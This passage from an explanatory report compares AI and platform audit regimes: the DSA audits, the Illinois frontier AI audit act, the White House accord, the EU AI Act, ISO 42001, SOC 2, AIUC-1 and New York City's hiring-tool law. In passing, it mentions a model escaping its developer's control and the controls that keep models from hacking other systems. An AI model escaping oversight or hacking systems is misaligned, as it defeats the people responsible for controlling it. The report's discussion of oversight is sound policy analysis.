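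BDO's opinion also shows why readers need to look beyond the label. BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of 75 obligations and a negative conclusion on none. It gave no conclusion on ten because the Commission was investigating them. It still labelled the overall opinion "Negative", adding "(Qualified)" in one place, although the Commission's rules require at least one negative conclusion for a negative opinion. BDO explained that it lacked sufficient evidence to form a conclusion, which is the wording of a disclaimer. EY was in much the same position with Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion, which fits the rules better.

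The other 14 obligations concerned situations that X said had not arisen, so BDO checked only the design of the processes. One of these obligations is to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is surprising that a platform of X's size had no such cases in ten months, and readers would benefit from knowing how BDO checked X's claim.

A third round was out by December 1, 2026, when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described a searchable library of the documents. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) expected this round to cover a code of conduct on disinformation for the first time, and thought auditors might use the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark.

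The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor has a year from that start to finish the report. The first audit of ChatGPT should therefore be complete by about the end of 2027. It will examine compliance with the Digital Services Act, so it won't by itself settle claims about the model's abilities.

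### The dispute over reasonable assurance

Booking.com has argued that reasonable assurance suits quantitative matters and questions with a yes-or-no answer. The results of the second round give this some support. By KPMG's count, 87% of conclusions on the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment were positive without comments, compared with only 30% of those on the duty to reduce the risks. Zornetta adds that reasonable assurance has few precedents for qualitative corporate systems, even in environmental and social reporting.

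Critics put more of the blame on the auditors. Holznagel mainly complains that they avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out legal interpretation, and EY used the text of each provision and any definitions Meta had supplied as its criteria. For example, Facebook took "without undue delay" to mean within 72 hours when handling complaints. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this second definition surprisingly generous to offenders, but found no case where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

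Definitions also differed between platforms. The DSA requires that users be able to change their recommendations through a "directly and easily accessible" option. Chapman reports that Pinterest took this to mean one click from a pop-up, while Snapchat took it to mean available to all users. Two platforms could therefore both receive a positive conclusion on this duty while offering quite different services.

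Critics also complain that auditors checked paperwork. Albert found that in the first round, auditors mostly confirmed that platforms had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but they did not say whether any feature already launched should have had one.

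The auditors have a reasonable defence, since the Commission's own rules direct them to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel reads this as permission to use the platform's metrics but not its interpretation of the law. The Commission's explanatory text fits that reading less well, because it calls for a "positive with comments" conclusion when a platform complies according to its own benchmarks and the auditor has remarks on them. An auditor who thought 72 hours was rather long could therefore follow the rules and still give a positive conclusion.

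But the rules do not fully excuse the auditors. The Commission also requires them to analyse whether a platform's measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which they cannot do just by checking that documents exist. The rules also allow auditors to run more tests than the minimum. The Commission could settle some of these questions, but as of December 2025 it had not formally responded to the disclaimers, according to Albert. Its guidelines on minors partly solve the problem of benchmarks by giving auditors an outside standard, but platforms do not have to follow them.

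The audits were still useful. Zornetta found that auditors identified material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency disclosures, and the reports made public many internal benchmarks that outsiders could then criticise. Reasonable assurance seems to have worked tolerably well on these narrower matters, but most of the reports provided less assurance about systemic risk than the term implies.

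Booking.com's distinction between quantitative and qualitative matters is useful, but reasonable assurance depends more on whether someone, preferably someone other than the company, has set specific criteria in advance. For example, the duty to write terms in "plain" and "intelligible" language is qualitative, but FTI checked X's terms with readability tests and stated the benchmark it used. Another auditor could repeat the tests, and readers could argue about the benchmark. Switching to limited assurance, as one response to the Commission's consultation proposed, would not supply specific criteria.

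The same applies to AI. An examiner could give reasonable assurance on the reworded refusal claim, because the parties have agreed on the requests, the scoring rules and the limit. A positive conclusion that "the developer has adequately managed the risks of its model" would probably resemble the weakest parts of the DSA audits.

### A checklist for reading a report

The answers to these questions are often in the appendices or the section on limitations.

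| Question | What to look for |
| --- | --- |
| What did the examiner examine? | The product, model version, settings and filters, or only documents about them |
| Against which criteria? | Who wrote them, and whether words such as "promptly" have a definition |
| With what access? | The examiner's own tests, logs and interviews, and anything the developer refused to provide |
| At what level? | "In our opinion", "nothing has come to our attention", or a list of results with no conclusion |
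| Over which dates? | The period covered, and what the developer has changed since |
| What did the examiner exclude? | Systems without assurance, claims without a conclusion, and controls that nobody tested because the occasion supposedly never arose |

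## Checking what a legal audit or a certificate establishes

Laws require some reports and certificates, and developers seek others to show their customers. Their titles can sound alike even when one examiner spent months on safety practices and another looked only at data security. None of the main schemes requires measuring whether the assistant in the running example complied with under 1% of harmful requests.

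### The Illinois audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must hire an independent third party to audit them every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

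The Act covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The developer must publish a framework describing how it manages these risks, and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

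All these duties are in Section 10 of the Act, and the auditor checks compliance with only that section. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, for example, is in Section 15, so a clean audit report would not by itself establish that the developer had reported its incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and summaries by other law firms describe the audit more broadly than the Act does, as covering all the developer's obligations under the Act.

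The framework has to cover ten topics, such as how the developer defines dangerous abilities and protects its model weights, but the developer decides what to promise on each. If its commitments were as vague as many of those Stelling and colleagues scored, the auditor would have little to test. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the audit is mostly a compliance review, not an adequacy review.

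Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Read literally, this extends the audit to the developer's public safety claims. An auditor might then have to judge whether a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, which would take specialist tests. The Act does not settle whether the audit should go that far, and auditors who quote a fixed price will be tempted to read it narrowly.

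### Which level of assurance Illinois requires

The Act does not name a level of assurance. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but defines neither term. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the AICPA's standards for auditing the accounts of unlisted companies, which require reasonable assurance. The AICPA's attestation standards fit an audit of legal compliance better, and they also require reasonable assurance for any conclusion about whether a company complied with a law. The accountant must do a full examination to reach that conclusion, because the standards prohibit a mere review of legal compliance.

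The auditor doesn't have to be an accountant. The Act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". A research organisation could reasonably argue that no standards for auditing AI safety are generally accepted yet, and so choose its own methods.

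The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied". This resembles the accountant's phrase "in all material respects", but the Act gives no threshold. Suppose a developer kept 38 of the 40 commitments in its framework, and the two it broke were to test whether its model helps with biological weapons and to review the results before release. Most readers would say it had not substantially complied, even though it kept 95% of its commitments. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and this list will probably be more informative than the overall finding.

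The report must include a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether the developer has made senior staff responsible for them and given those staff the power to fulfil that responsibility. Latham & Watkins suggest that these controls could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and a procedure for escalating incidents. The Act doesn't require an opinion on whether the controls work, or specify criteria for judging them. By contrast, auditors of large listed American companies use a recognised framework to give an opinion on whether controls over financial reporting are effective. An Illinois auditor could describe the controls as they stood on one day, without testing whether staff used them all year.

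The most natural reading is that Illinois expects reasonable assurance on compliance with Section 10 and sets no particular level of assurance for the controls, though other readings are possible. The European Commission avoided this uncertainty in its rules for platform audits by explicitly requiring reasonable assurance.

### Access, independence and publication in Illinois

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. For security reasons, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions could conflict with the auditing standards that the Act invokes, which require auditors to keep records detailed enough for another experienced auditor to follow the work. The two sides could store the audit file at the developer's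 offices, but the developer would then hold the evidence about itself.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings. Owning shares would clearly count as a financial interest, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract would, since the Act does not define the term. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act does not provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. In these respects the scheme resembles the old system in Gujarat, although the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest in the report.

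Employees may also hesitate to talk to the auditor. An earlier text of the Illinois bill protected safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but it did not list the auditor among the protected recipients. The dismissals at OpenAI make this gap significant, and a developer could close it by promising in writing to protect staff who talk to the auditor.

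Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe, as far as those concerns allow, what kind of material it removed and why. The Attorney General and the state emergency agency also receive a redacted copy. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor, and the duty to have a framework begins in January 2028, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

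A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least about $1 million, so a developer would save little or nothing by taking the audit seriously instead of paying the fine once. Bad publicity may be the stronger incentive to comply, but it can also discourage a thorough report. The law firm Cooley warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits, which gives developers a reason to prefer an auditor who writes little.

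### California and Virginia

Two California bills focus on the auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The coalition, an advocacy group, testified in favour of third-party auditing while legislators considered the bills.

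According to the coalition, these measures regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. California's existing law on frontier models doesn't require this either. It requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins distinguishes from a duty to be audited. New York State's law on frontier models takes the same approach.

An entry in California's register will show that an auditor may legally offer the service. It will also show that the auditor can find a hidden ability in a language model only if the state requires proof of that skill for registration. The standards could still be useful outside California. If enough auditors adopt them, Illinois could cite something more specific when it asks for generally accepted standards.

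Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027. Until then, there can be no Virginia audit or auditor's licence.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

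Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
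4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

Trump called the accord morally binding and thought that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. This order is odd because an examiner needs criteria before accepting the work. An auditor who signs in December will be agreeing to assess controls against standards that the developer may not finish until a month later. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete their work.

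Desai's objection that the accord does not define a qualified assessor or independence still applies after these announcements. Desai also points out that the accord has no rules on conflicts of interest. He wants assessors to disclose their business with a developer before they start and to submit to independent quality review. A stricter accord would also need to cover disputes, because the current one gives an evaluator no particular protection if they report a serious vulnerability and the developer responds by trying to narrow the evaluation's scope.

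The external auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing the result. Customers therefore learn nothing about how a developer's models behave from an announcement that it has hired an auditor, and they learn little about its controls until someone publishes the audit's criteria and conclusion.

Illinois may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own audit if the federal requirements include independent audits at least as strict as the state's and other conditions are met. The accord seems unlikely to qualify, since it is voluntary and sets almost no requirements for the audit.

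### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use, and for general-purpose models.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses on the Act's list, including hiring and the marking of exams, the provider does this itself. It reviews its own quality management system and technical documents, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. No outside examiner takes part, so the mark on a hiring tool gives no independent assurance.

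An outside examiner, called a *notified body*, has a role in two main cases. The provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies faces, must use a notified body if it has not fully applied recognised European standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require a notified body. For a biometric system, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documents, can run its own tests if the provider's tests are inadequate, and can ask for access to the model as a last resort. Its certificate lasts at most four years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

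These duties were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. It does not require an outsider to do this, nor does it require a conformity assessment merely because a large language model is powerful. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet the Act's duties, does call for independent external evaluation of systemic risks. The two main exceptions are when the developer can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, and when it has searched early for qualified evaluators and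 found none. Because there are so few evaluators, the second exception could become common.

The evaluators run tests and report what they find, but the code does not require them to give a conclusion at a stated level of assurance. Their reports go to the Commission's AI Office as part of a larger document on the model. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

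The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. Its powers to enforce the rules for these models began in August 2026. Such an evaluation could be the most independent examination in any of the new schemes, because the developer neither chooses nor pays the examiner. But this is a power to investigate, not a yearly audit, so the absence of a Commission finding is not evidence that a model is safe.

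Vietnam's written requirements go further. According to Cooley, high-risk systems there need conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and after significant changes.

### Certificates and reports that companies buy

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's procedures for managing AI, not the behaviour of its models. The standard lists 38 controls, such as assessing how a system affects people and recording where data came from. A company can leave out controls it considers unnecessary if it justifies doing so. It also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so it could certify the team behind one product and leave out its research group.

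The certifier first checks whether the company is ready, then audits how the system works in practice. The certificate normally lasts three years, with at least one smaller audit a year. Outsiders usually see the certificate and its scope but not the audit report. In January 2025, Anthropic announced a certificate issued by Schellman, the firm that Desai runs.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It takes an older standard for all certifiers of management systems and adds rules for AI, including what auditors must know and how much time they must spend. The older standard already prohibits a certifier from certifying a management system it recently helped a client set up. Accreditation against these rules makes it less likely that a certificate came from someone who knows nothing about AI, but the certificate still covers only the management system.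 A company could define a harmful answer too narrowly, follow its procedures perfectly, and keep its certificate while its assistant answered dangerous requests.

A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance about a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 2 report, which covers a period, can be good evidence that few employees could reach customers' conversations. It is close to irrelevant to the refusal claim, because an assistant could comply with every request for help with a weapon while the company's access controls worked as intended. The full report normally goes only to customers and others who know enough to interpret it, often under a confidentiality agreement.

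AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the insurance and certification company AIUC, comes closer to assessing behaviour because it combines a check of the audited company's safeguards with technical tests of the agent. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Desai describes a 2026 package that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2 and includes quarterly retests. These partly address the problem of reports going out of date, but a company that changes its agent every two weeks will release about six versions between tests.

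The certificate alone does not give a failure rate either. To compare it with the refusal claim, a customer would need to know which version the testers used, how they chose their attacks, how many they tried and how many succeeded. The accountant's opinion on security controls, the other half of the package, may carry reasonable assurance, but extending that assurance to the tests of the agent would be an abstraction error.

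AIUC has a commercial interest in issuing certificates, since it wrote the standard and sells services based on it. Its insurance business could partly offset that interest, because an insurer that relied on lax certificates would eventually have to pay the resulting claims. However, it would pay only for the kinds of harm it had agreed to cover.

The table compares the schemes, with the New York City law on hiring tools in the last row.

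| Scheme | What the examiner checks, and against what | Who examines | Level of assurance | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois Act | Compliance with Section 10, largely the developer's own framework | A third party that the developer hires | Not stated; the wording suggests reasonable | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No audit required; the state is to set standards | Registered auditors | Left to the standards | The register of auditors |
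| Virginia HB 797 | No audit yet; a study of licensing | Nobody yet | None yet | Recommendations for a law |
| White House Accord | Whether internal controls work; no common criteria | An auditor or evaluator that the developer hires | Not stated | Nothing required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system and its documents, against the Act | Usually the provider; sometimes a notified body | Not stated | The CE mark and a declaration |
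| EU code for general-purpose models | Systemic risks of the model | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Not stated | A summary at most |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system, against the standard | A certifier | Neither of the accountants' levels | A certificate and its scope |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and similar matters, against AICPA criteria | An accountant | Reasonable | Usually nothing |
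| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the safeguards around it, against AIUC's standard | Auditors and technical testers | Neither of the accountants' levels | A certificate |
| Local Law 144 | A hiring tool's results by sex and ethnic group, using the city's formula | An independent auditor | Not stated | A summary on the employer's website |

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, the hiring-tool law to which Lam and colleagues applied their method, is one of the few AI audit mandates with a track record. The city has enforced it since July 2023. The law requires each tool to have had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool recommends 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

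Few employers seem to have posted audit reports online. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers may not all have broken the law, because some probably used no such tool. The city's rules also cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or carries more weight than any other factor. An employer can decide that its tool falls outside this definition without announcing the decision. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the resulting situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law. Employers also have a motive to interpret the definition narrowly, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate sue.

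Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to get data from the companies that made or used the tools. The paper concludes that the law failed to create an effective audit regime.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city department responsible. The department relied mainly on complaints, and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. A candidate who never learns that software rejected the application has no reason to complain. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about such tools, operators failed to direct 75% of them correctly. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's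 auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave less room for interpretation than New York's definition of a hiring tool. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the earlier text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the state to publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will be able to compare that list with the audit reports on developers' websites and easily notice if a listed company's report is missing. A developer could still misjudge or conceal how much computing power it used.

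Illinois is less well protected against poor audits than against missing ones. A second review of the same companies found 17 cases where the first had found one, and the Illinois Act does not require a second review. The state can charge developers for the cost of running the scheme, and only a few companies are likely to meet both thresholds. The state could therefore afford to read every report closely and hire specialists to repeat part of one audit each year, chosen at random after the auditors have finished.
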